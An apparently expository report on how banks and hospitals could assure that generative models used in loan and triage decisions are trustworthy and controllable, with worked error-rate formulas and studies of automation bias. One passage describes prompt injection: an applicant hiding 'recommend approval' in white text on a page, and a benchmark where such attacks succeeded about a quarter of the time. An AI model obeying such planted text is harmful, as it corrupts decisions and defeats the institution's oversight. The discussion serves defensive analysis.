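# Trustworthy and Controllable Generative Models in High-Stakes Decisions: What Assurance Would Require

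## Generative models in consequential decisions, and what assurance means

A generative model produces open-ended output, such as text, by sampling it piece by piece from probabilities learned from data. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Banks and hospitals adopted language models mostly for office work, and some are now moving them closer to decisions such as who gets a loan or which patient a doctor sees first. An institution that relies on a model in such decisions should offer some proof that the model deserves that reliance (its trustworthiness) and that people can correct or stop it (its controllability). It also has to show that any claims it makes about the model's inner workings are true.

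In a hypothetical example, an applicant asks a bank for a personal loan of €15,000 and uploads payslips, six months of bank statements and a letter explaining a gap in employment. The bank gives these documents, its lending policy and an instruction to a language model that it rents from a supplier. The model recommends approval or refusal and gives a few paragraphs of reasons. A loan officer reads the recommendation and reasons, can open the documents, and decides. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same arrangement. In that paper, the loan officer used to work through credit scores, income statements and employment history in a set order. Now the officer also receives an AI recommendation with the main risk factors, and has to follow, modify or override it.

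### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the applicant's documents into tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vector to its first layer.

A layer is a computation that takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised vector for each. One part, called attention, mixes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "refused" in an applicant's letter can reflect who refused what. Another part transforms each vector separately. Large models stack dozens of layers, and the intermediate numbers passed between and within them are called activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which define the arithmetic, stay the same from one applicant to the next. Training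 adjusts billions of weights until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. They don't choose particular weights to represent income or debt, so no one can simply look up where the model represents them.

The last layer yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

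p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. Suppose that only two tokens matter when the model gives its recommendation: "approve", with a score of 2, and "refuse", with a score of 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5 they are about 88% and 12%, and as T approaches zero the probability of "approve" approaches 100%. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one until it produces an end marker.

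At T = 1 in the toy case, the bank would get opposite recommendations about 39% of the time if it submitted the same file twice. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but small numerical differences between runs on real hardware can still change the recommendation when the two options are almost equally likely. If the model writes its recommendation before its reasons, it generates the reasons from text that already includes the recommendation, so they may fit the recommendation without describing what led to it. Many current models write out long working before they answer, but this doesn't guarantee faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the process that produced the output.

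### The contrast with a credit scorecard

Lenders have used statistical models for decades. The classic one is the scorecard, a fixed list of inputs, each worth a set number of points. Five years in the same job might add 40 points, and a recent missed payment might subtract 60. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone above a cut-off. Two applicants with the same entries get the same score, and a clerk can work out by hand which entry lowered an applicant's score the most.

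The language model has no such list. Everything in the documents is an input, including things the bank would never put on a scorecard, such as the grammar of the letter or a passing mention of illness. The output is free text, so unlike a scorecard's it can also contain invented facts, usually called hallucinations. For example, the written reasons may cite a debt that appears nowhere in the bank statements. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Systems that score and classify raise familiar questions of validation, drift and bias, while systems that summarise and draft add hallucination and doubt about where a statement came from. One supplier's platform may do both, so a bank can't always tell from the product's name which problems to expect.

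A model's answers also vary with how a file is written. A paraphrase that keeps every fact can shift the token probabilities, and so can a fact that should not affect the decision. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment on the effect of such facts. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center took real emergency records from two hospital systems and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one of each pair later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to put first, then changed a single detail in the record. Across 221,556 tests, a stigmatising detail pushed some high-risk patients down the queue. This is a popular account and "some" is vague, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. A scorecard with no box for the detail would have ignored it, though scorecards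 can pick up similar biases through proxy inputs.

A scorecard stays the same until the lender changes it, whereas the supplier of a rented model can change it without the lender. US bank supervisors have noticed this difference, and in November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) mainly covers generative systems and agents, which take actions by themselves, and leaves non-generative models under the OCC's existing guidance on model risk. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), one reason for the split is that validating a system once may not be enough where its outputs vary from run to run, or where updates, prompts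 or third parties change its behaviour. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that examiners may also check whether contracts require suppliers to warn a bank before they change a model.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision about a person is high-stakes if an error in it can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. The UNGP Reporting Framework's *SEVERE HUMAN RIGHTS IMPACT*, a definition for companies that report on human rights, defines an impact as severe based on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) or its irremediability (how hard it is to restore people to where they were). Scope is easy to overlook in lending. A loan officer who misjudges one kind of applicant harms those who come to that desk, but a model that makes the same error can harm every such applicant at every branch.

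Reversibility deserves separate treatment from scale, scope and probability, as in the Council of Europe's guidance on assessing AI risks. A bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal the following week, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat or car the money was for. A missed heart attack isn't reversible at all. Article 7(2) of the European Union's AI Act sets out the criteria that the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. One criterion is whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", and under the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as such.

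The remaining issue is whether the affected person can contest the decision. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, describe contestability, in its older sense, as mechanisms by which people can understand, shape and challenge a model's predictions or decisions. Other criteria in Article 7(2), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bear on whether such mechanisms are useful in practice: how far people depend on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out, and how far the institution outweighs them in knowledge, authority or economic position. An applicant whom the bank refuses for "insufficient income" can send another payslip, but has nothing to answer if told only that the application didn't meet the bank's criteria. Even a good reason may come too late for the patient in the emergency queue, who can be harmed before any appeal, so more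 of the protection has to be in place beforehand.

Building on other scholars' work, Sanchez and Yu argue that people should be able to challenge a system's reasoning when an institution designs and configures it, as well as on appeal after it has produced an answer. In the bank's case, people could then challenge the lending policy in the model's instructions as well as a single refusal. Sanchez and Yu also warn that an unreliable account of a model's reasoning creates a false sense of security. An applicant given a wrong account would spend the appeal disputing reasons that didn't lead to the refusal.

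### Drafting, recommending, deciding

A model can play different parts in such a decision. A drafting model writes text that a person checks and uses, such as a summary of the applicant's bank statements. A recommending model, like the bank's, proposes an outcome, but a person makes the final decision. A deciding model's output takes effect without anyone approving it first.

A model's role affects the risk more than its sophistication does. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following program with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the lending examples, which put "real-time credit decisioning" in the top tier, Critical, and AI-assisted underwriting one tier below, in High. The AI Act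 has a related test in Article 6(3), quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*. A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

Material influence is hard to rule out, even when a model only writes drafts. A summary that leaves out an applicant's second job makes a refusal more likely. In a Dartmouth study, six language models drafted replies to real, anonymised patient messages. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports that the drafts contained errors and over-diagnosed. Clinicians tend to ask when a pain began and how bad it is, whereas the models tended to go straight to a cause. A doctor who edits such a draft starts from a diagnosis that no clinician has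 yet made. A model meant only to recommend can also end up deciding. PYMNTS reports the OCC's warning that a person who merely clicks "approve" doesn't provide real oversight, so a bank can't keep its model in an advisory role just by writing that role into a policy.

Generative models seem to be used most heavily for drafting. According to Financial Express' *Making every minute count*, an AI platform at HN Reliance Foundation Hospital in Mumbai supports nearly 90% of progress notes and handovers and has cut nursing handover time by nearly half. The hospital says clinicians review every note before it enters a patient's record. Sanchez and Yu cite a figure of over half a million clinicians with access to AI tools provided by NHS England, but this shows little about what the clinicians use them for.

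Generative models have a smaller and more closely monitored record of making recommendations in health care. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave patients with an urgent primary care appointment access to AMIE, a chatbot that asked about symptoms, took a history, offered possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the clinician. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on 98 patients seen between April and November 2025. The clinicians who monitored the conversations never had to stop one for safety. They flagged one hallucination and supplied clinical clarification in five cases. This is encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the 95% confidence interval includes a true stop rate as high as about 3%, which in a busy clinic would mean a stop every few days.

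In lending, the nearest documented case is at Deutsche Bank. Its technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, told Reuters that AI was cutting some decisions on loans to smaller companies from weeks to minutes, in a project that went live in the summer of 2026, according to CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*. The German version of the interview, *Deutsche Bank macht sich fit für die "KI-Ökonomie"* (Sims and Ersen, 2026), describes the same speed-up as the goal of a project still under way. Neither account gives figures for the loans or identifies the model as generative, and the borrowers are companies, not individuals. In May 2026, the OCC reported that the banking industry was using generative AI and agents mainly for productivity and customer experience, but might extend them to "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI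 Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The imaginary bank is therefore probably a little ahead of common practice.

### Interpretability, explanation and assurance

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a particular output or decision came about. Ramachandram and colleagues distinguish between how the model works inside and why it made a particular decision. A scorecard offers both interpretability and explanations, because the points that explain a refusal are the same points that produced it. The language model will generate a fluent explanation for any recommendation on request, but the bank may still understand almost nothing about what happened in the model's layers.

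Assurance is justified confidence, resting on evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in its intended use. The OCC uses the word more narrowly, for evidence that the controls around a system continue to work. In the wider sense it also takes in claims about the model itself, and an assurance case is the structured argument that ties such claims to their evidence. The bank might write the following, with figures made up for illustration:

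*For personal loans under €20,000, the model overlooks a documented debt in fewer than one application in a hundred, as a test on 3,000 past applications found.*

The bank's claim is that the model overlooks debts in fewer than 1% of applications. The evidence is the test, and the context is the kind and size of loan. Suppose the test found 18 overlooked debts in 3,000 applications. That is a rate of 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to about 0.95%, so the evidence narrowly supports the claim. Two overlooked debts in 300 applications would be nearly the same rate, but the interval would reach up to about 2.4%, so the bank would not have shown that its claim was true, though it might well be.

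A sound test can stop applying when the context changes. If the bank starts to use the model for small firms, whose debts appear in annual accounts instead of bank statements, the 3,000 applications in the test no longer resemble the ones the model handles. If the supplier replaces the model in March, the test describes a model the bank no longer uses. A claim can also be true and well supported but too narrow for its purpose. A model that rarely overlooks a debt may still give the loan officer reasons that played no part in its recommendation.

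## Trustworthiness and controllability defined, and whether each needs the other

A bank might rely on a model that is almost always right, even if nobody can correct it. It might also rely on a model that often makes mistakes if loan officers catch them in time. Whether trustworthiness and controllability can substitute for each other depends partly on how people define them, and the main definitions differ.

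### Definitions of trustworthiness

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page that collects definitions from their AI standards, also defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence that a system will behave as intended. A loan officer can therefore trust a bad model or distrust a good one. Stakeholders' expectations vary, which is a problem for the definition of trustworthiness. The bank may expect few defaults, while the applicant expects the model to consider a letter explaining an employment gap, and a model could easily meet one expectation and fail the other. The requirement to be verifiable is more useful, because the supplier's word isn't enough to meet it.

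The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a trustworthy system in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest and warns that the characteristics can conflict. The list helps a bank plan its tests, but it doesn't specify how much of each characteristic is enough for a €15,000 loan.

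The philosopher Onora O'Neill starts with the person who has to decide whether to trust. In *A Question of Trust* (2002) and *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she argues that more trust is a poor aim in itself, because trust is only valuable when people place it in something that deserves it. To judge that, they need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. O'Neill writes mainly about people and institutions. Honesty clearly applies to the bank and the supplier, but it is unclear what it would mean for a language model. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) likewise separates the trustworthiness of a product from that of the organisation providing it. An applicant can't test the model, but may be able to find out whether the bank publishes its error rates and answers complaints.

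A workable definition is that a system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated use, based on evidence that others can check. The requirement for evidence comes from ISO and IEC, and the focus on a specific task comes from O'Neill.

### Definitions of controllability

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in its functioning. The standard lists the term under "Terms related to trustworthiness", but leaves it out of its examples of trustworthiness characteristics, which include reliability, safety and transparency. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, treats human oversight as one part of trustworthiness. Under that definition, a trustworthy model must have some controllability, so it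 is better to define the two properties separately and then ask whether there is a reason to want both.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) adds two conditions. The system has to show its state to the controller, and it has to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. In the bank, the officer sees the recommendation and the reasons for it, and can switch the model off or tell it to count income from a second job. A working off switch would probably meet both conditions, even if no instruction ever improved the model's recommendations. The specification counts side effects among the drawbacks of control, but leaves open who the controller is. An amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), is still a draft, with publication planned for March 2027.

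Lending requires a stricter definition. Controllability here is the degree to which a named person at the bank can make the system produce a wanted result, or stop it, without causing worse errors. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, offers a way to measure part of this.

### Which outputs can an instruction reach?

Control theorists ask which outputs an input can produce from a given starting point. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts this question to generative models. The starting point is the opening of a conversation, the inputs are the user's prompts, and a measuring tool assigns each output a value, such as its length or formality. The reachable set contains every value that some permitted sequence of prompts can produce from that opening. A model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every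 opening.

No model would pass that test exactly, so Cheng and colleagues loosen it. They accept values within a tolerance γ of the target, ignore outcomes with a probability below p, and require only a share 1 − α of openings to reach a value. They then work out how many tries a tester needs. Divide the possible values into N bins. If a bin has probability at least p, then m independent tries will all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one such bin is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

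m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N tries in any case. The formula requires no knowledge of the model's insides, which suits a bank that rents its model. With two outcomes, "approve" and "refuse", and p and δ both at 5%, the bank would need 72 tries on a single application.

To extend the result to applications in general, the bank would repeat the test on a random sample of files and keep only the outcomes that every sampled file could reach. With the settings from Cheng and colleagues' experiments (α = 10%, and 5% for each of the other error allowances), 64 files with 166 tries each would be enough, or about 10,600 runs. An outcome that fewer than 90% of files can reach would almost never pass. But because a single failure among the 64 files rules an outcome out, even one that 95% of files can reach would pass only about 4% of the time, so a pass is stronger evidence than a fail.

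In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues prompted three small language models to write a story with a given degree of formality between 0 and 1. A separate model scored the result. If the score missed the target by more than 0.1, the next prompt included the score and whether the story had been too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the whole range of formality from at least 90% of openings. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't.

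A model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole formality range. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length, it covered only 7% of the range, compared with 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 61% for Gemma3-4B. Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable when asked for an odd or an even number. SmolLM3-3B followed most of these requests correctly but still failed the test because its behaviour depended too much on the opening. A bank that measured only average accuracy would miss this kind of failure.

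A model that can reach a value with some prompt may also still miss that value when asked for it. Without examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Feedback often made models overshoot. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B had to write something 96.31% formal. Its first answer scored 99.72%, which was within the tolerance. After each correction it swapped a few words, from "at once" to "immediately" to "without delay" and back to "at once", but the score stayed near 99.6%.

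These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and larger Qwen models did better, so a frontier model would probably score well on formality, but that wouldn't establish that it is controllable on loan files. Cheng and colleagues stress that a guarantee holds only for the prompts, openings and measuring tool used in the test, so the bank would have to repeat the test after changing any of them. They tested prompts, but the same method could assess steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. The method can show whether someone can get the model to answer "approve", but not whether that is the right answer for a given applicant.

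### Four kinds of model

Suppose the bank has the system it wants, in which the model gets 1% of applications wrong and officers can reliably correct the errors they find.

Now suppose the model is just as accurate, but the bank has wired it to the payment system and given nobody the power to overrule it. Of 10,000 applications a year, it gets 100 wrong, and all 100 decisions stand. This could still be an improvement if officers working alone used to get 500 wrong. People rely on plenty of things they can't correct, such as pocket calculators, so a model can deserve reliance without being controllable. But the evidence for relying on it covers only the conditions it was tested under. If an update by the supplier raised the error rate to 5%, the bank would make 400 more wrong decisions a year and couldn't stop them.

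An obedient but error-prone model has the opposite problem. It gets 10% of applications wrong, but changes its recommendation whenever the officer objects. This is useful if the officer has spotted a real mistake. But if the officer has misread a payslip, the model drops a correct recommendation and writes fluent reasons for the wrong one. It would do very well on a test of reachable outputs, because the officer can get "approve" or "refuse" for any file. However, the final decision is only as good as the officer's judgement, and the officer may become more confident in a mistaken view once the model agrees with it.

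A bank should not use a lending model that errs often and is hard to correct, but it may do so without noticing. Loan officers may have an override button but no time to use it. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, among the problems of systems that keep a person in the loop. A 10% error rate would then go uncorrected even though the bank formally has control over the model's decisions.

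### Who holds the control

Several parties can change what the model does, in different ways. The supplier can retrain, update or withdraw the model. The bank writes the instructions and the lending policy, sets the temperature and decides whether to use the model. The officer can overrule individual recommendations. The applicant can supply documents and, if the bank allows it, contest the result.

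These powers don't substitute for each other. An officer who notices that the model ignores income from second jobs can fix the current file, but only the bank or the supplier can correct the pattern. Even the bank can't make every repair. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which suppliers of closed models don't give. Only the supplier can make a repair that depends on such a method. The supplier also serves other customers, and an update that suits them might undo instructions that the bank has spent months adjusting.

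The applicant should have some control, but through the right channel. Syed and colleagues explain that current language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. An applicant could hide "recommend approval" in white letters on a white page, and the model might obey it. In a benchmark that the survey describes, such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. So a model that follows instructions more readily gives the bank more control only if it follows the right person's instructions. Calling a system "controllable" means little without specifying who can change what, and how quickly. Regulators attach legal duties to some of these roles.

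### An argument for aiming at both

The case for wanting a model that is both trustworthy and controllable can be set out in four premises:

1. In a high-stakes decision, errors must be rare, or someone must catch them in time.
2. A generative model's errors are not rare enough in all the conditions in which people use it.
3. People need signs of error to catch errors.
4. Correction must not spoil more than it mends.

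If all four hold, the bank should look for both a model with a low error rate and a way to correct the model selectively. A low error rate alone doesn't protect the bank when conditions change, and the ability to intervene doesn't help if the officer doesn't know when to use it.

The demand that errors be rare or caught in time is reasonable, but there are other ways to deal with errors. The bank could make them less harmful, for instance by using the model only for loans under €2,000 or by letting refused applicants get a new review within two days. It could also compensate people afterwards. These measures work better for loans than for emergency patients. Whether errors are rare enough also depends on how often they happen without the model. If officers alone get 5% of applications wrong, a model that gets 3% wrong is an improvement, even though 3% is still a lot of people.

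The claim that errors are too common in some kinds of cases to go without case-by-case correction is empirical, and the bank has to check it for its own use. There are general reasons to expect it to hold. In the emergency-room experiment that Alexander describes, one irrelevant detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue. *Meaningful human control* (2021) argues more broadly that nobody can predict precisely how people and AI will behave together over time, because AI systems keep encountering new situations. Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed and the model gets 6 of them wrong, along with 4 of the other 970. The overall error rate is 1%, but for the self-employed it is 20%. Still, the claim could be false for a narrow and stable use, such as checking whether a payslip has a date on it, and there the bank might reasonably do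 without case-by-case correction.

An officer who can reverse the model's recommendations needs some sign of which ones are wrong. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and the officer reverses 100 at random. On average, the officer will correct 10 wrong recommendations and reverse 90 right ones. Random reversal only helps if the model is wrong more than half the time. A useful sign is one that appears more often when the model is wrong, such as a debt in the written reasons that isn't in the bank statements, or two runs on the same file that disagree. The officer's own reading of the documents can also help if it is independent of the model's. Experiments with professional users are needed to find out how well people use such signs.

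Signs of error in individual cases are essential for the officer at the desk but less so for the bank, which can find a pattern of errors by picking files at random and reviewing each one thoroughly. If a certain mistake affects 2% of files, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing at least one example. This review comes too late for most of the applicants already affected, but it lets the bank correct its instructions or stop using the model.

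### When correction does more good than harm

The requirement that correction not spoil more than it mends can be made exact. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of wrong recommendations that the officer puts right, and f the share of right recommendations that the officer changes to wrong ones. Before correction the share of wrong decisions is e. Afterwards it is

e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

The first term counts the errors that the officer leaves in place, and the second counts new ones. Correction reduces the number of errors only if

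c × e > f × (1 − e)

With 1,000 applications, e = 10%, c = 40% and f = 5%, the model gets 100 wrong and 900 right. The officer corrects 40 of the 100 and spoils 45 of the 900, so the bank ends up with 105 wrong decisions, up from 100. The total rises even though the officer catches 40% of errors and spoils only 5% of correct answers, because there are nine times as many correct answers to spoil. With f at 4%, the officer would spoil 36, and the bank would end up with 96 wrong decisions.

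Dividing both sides by f × e gives c/f > (1 − e)/e. At an error rate of 10%, the officer has to be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one, and at 1%, more than 99 times as likely. A more accurate model therefore makes it harder for the officer's overrides to help, and an officer whose overrides helped last year may do harm after an upgrade. A bank that gets a more accurate model should probably ask its officers to overrule it less often, on stronger signs of error, and put more effort into random audits, appeals and the ability to switch the model off.

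The same condition applies to switching the model off, which replaces every recommendation with the officer's unaided decision. If officers alone get 12% of applications wrong, and are no more likely to err where the model did, they would correct 88 of the model's 100 errors but get 108 of its 900 correct answers wrong. The bank would then have 120 wrong decisions instead of 100, so it would do better to leave the model on. If an update raised the model's error rate to 15%, switching it off would be better.

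Repairs to the model work the same way. A new instruction that makes the model count income from second jobs might also make it count a one-off gift as income. Here, c is the share of wrong recommendations that the change corrects, and f is the share of correct ones that it makes wrong. In their checklist for interpretability research, Orgad and colleagues likewise require an intervention to have a targeted effect without degrading the model's other capabilities. Whether steering can meet this requirement has to be tested experimentally.

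So far every error has counted equally, which is rarely fair. If the errors that the officer mends do an average harm of H(m) and the errors that the officer introduces do an average harm of H(s), the condition becomes

c × e × H(m) > f × (1 − e) × H(s)

The officer who corrects 40 decisions and makes 45 wrong increases the number of errors, but the overrides can still be worth having if a bad loan does three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If the officer stops 40 loans to people who couldn't have repaid them and refuses 45 people who could, the overrides prevent 120 units of harm and cause 45. If the officer instead approves 40 wrongly refused applicants and 45 who will default, the overrides prevent 40 units of harm and cause 135.

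In an emergency department, the weights may be more unequal. Suppose a model overlooks 20 urgent patients in 1,000, and nurses catch 10 of them but also move up 98 patients who could have waited. If missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as moving a patient up needlessly, the nurses prevent 200 units of harm and cause 98. But in a crowded department, moving a patient up needlessly makes someone else wait, so the harm depends on who is delayed.

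Someone has to choose the weights. A default harms the bank directly, while the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrongful refusal, so the two could disagree about whether the same officer's record shows that the overrides help. The record will also be incomplete, because the bank eventually learns which approved borrowers defaulted but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate c or f from loan outcomes alone. It could have a second team decide a sample of refused applications without seeing the first result, or approve a small random share of borderline refusals and see who repays. The second method costs money and exposes some borrowers to debts they can't manage, but it produces actual repayment data.

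## What professionals need when they decide with a model's help

Overrides do more good than harm only if the loan officer can pick out the wrong recommendations. Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing the €15,000 loan because of payments of €410 a month to another lender. The officer has to judge how much checking this needs, find the payments in the bank statements, notice that they stopped in March, and approve the loan despite the recommendation. A clinician has to check a suggested diagnosis against symptoms and scans in a similar way. An officer can do all the checking and still accept a wrong recommendation, for instance if overruling the model takes a written justification and accepting its advice takes one click. Regulators may require someone to oversee the model, but that requirement doesn't help the officer find the errors.

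### Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they accept. The overall acceptance rate isn't enough because it doesn't show which advice people reject. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a professional who rejects exactly those 100 has the same 90% acceptance rate as one who rejects 100 at random.

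People can rely on a model without trusting it, because reliance is behaviour and trust is an attitude. An officer who distrusts the model may still accept everything it recommends on a busy afternoon. Satisfaction with an explanation is different from both. An officer can find the written reasons clear and helpful even when they cite a debt that doesn't exist.

Even the two separate rates can mislead, because people sometimes make the same mistake as the model without its help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations and ran hidden in the background in the rest. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis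 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The estimated effect of seeing the suggestion is therefore 17 percentage points, and with so few consultations, even that difference could be due to chance.

A study that uses only correct advice can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct diagnostic advice, so someone who accepted all of it without reading it would have gotten every diagnosis right.

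*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. The same could be true in lending, where a model might save a loan officer ten minutes by finding the right page of a bank statement, even if the officer then rejects its recommendation. But a bank that relies on its officers to stop wrong recommendations still has to know how many they accept.

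### What professionals ask for

Orgad and colleagues argue that a radiologist needs to know whether a suggested diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that a map of the pixels that influenced it helps little. Sanchez and Yu add that experts have limited time, so explanations should use terms and formats they already know. For a loan officer, that might mean the bank's usual affordability worksheet, with each figure linked to a line in a payslip or statement. Both papers rest on general arguments, not surveys of professionals.

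Surveys tend to find that clinicians like explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated one kind of heat map as easy to understand and trustworthy. The heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model. The review also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

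Members of the public ask for similar things. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants looked for sources to check the details, and one said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. Many also took its explanation to be an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached the answer. An officer doesn't need a faithful account to check whether a debt exists, but could easily conclude too much from confirming that it does.

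People's preferences are a poor guide to what improves their decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice in three formats. The radiologists found all three about equally helpful, but those with the best format were 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those with the worst.

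Most of this evidence comes from medicine, so applying it to loan officers involves some guesswork. It is easier to check a written reason against a payslip than against a scan, so links to documents may help loan officers more than they help radiologists.

### How wrong advice affects experts

In December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a large experiment in *JAMA* on automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

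*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided judgement, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Bad advice can therefore leave clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that explanations didn't prevent this, even though they showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

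Experience only partly protects professionals from a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The bank's officers would see runs of correct recommendations much longer than ten, which might make the problem worse.

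Neither experiment used a language model. According to the review, fluent, confident text would plausibly strengthen automation bias, but the studies it covered hadn't tested this directly.

In a 2025 trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. *Trust or Verify?* describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

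The group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If those percentages cover all six cases and the flawed advice did harm only in the three cases where it appeared, accuracy on those three was about 29 points lower. The trial had no unaided group, so the gap isn't a pure measure of automation bias. Some of it may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

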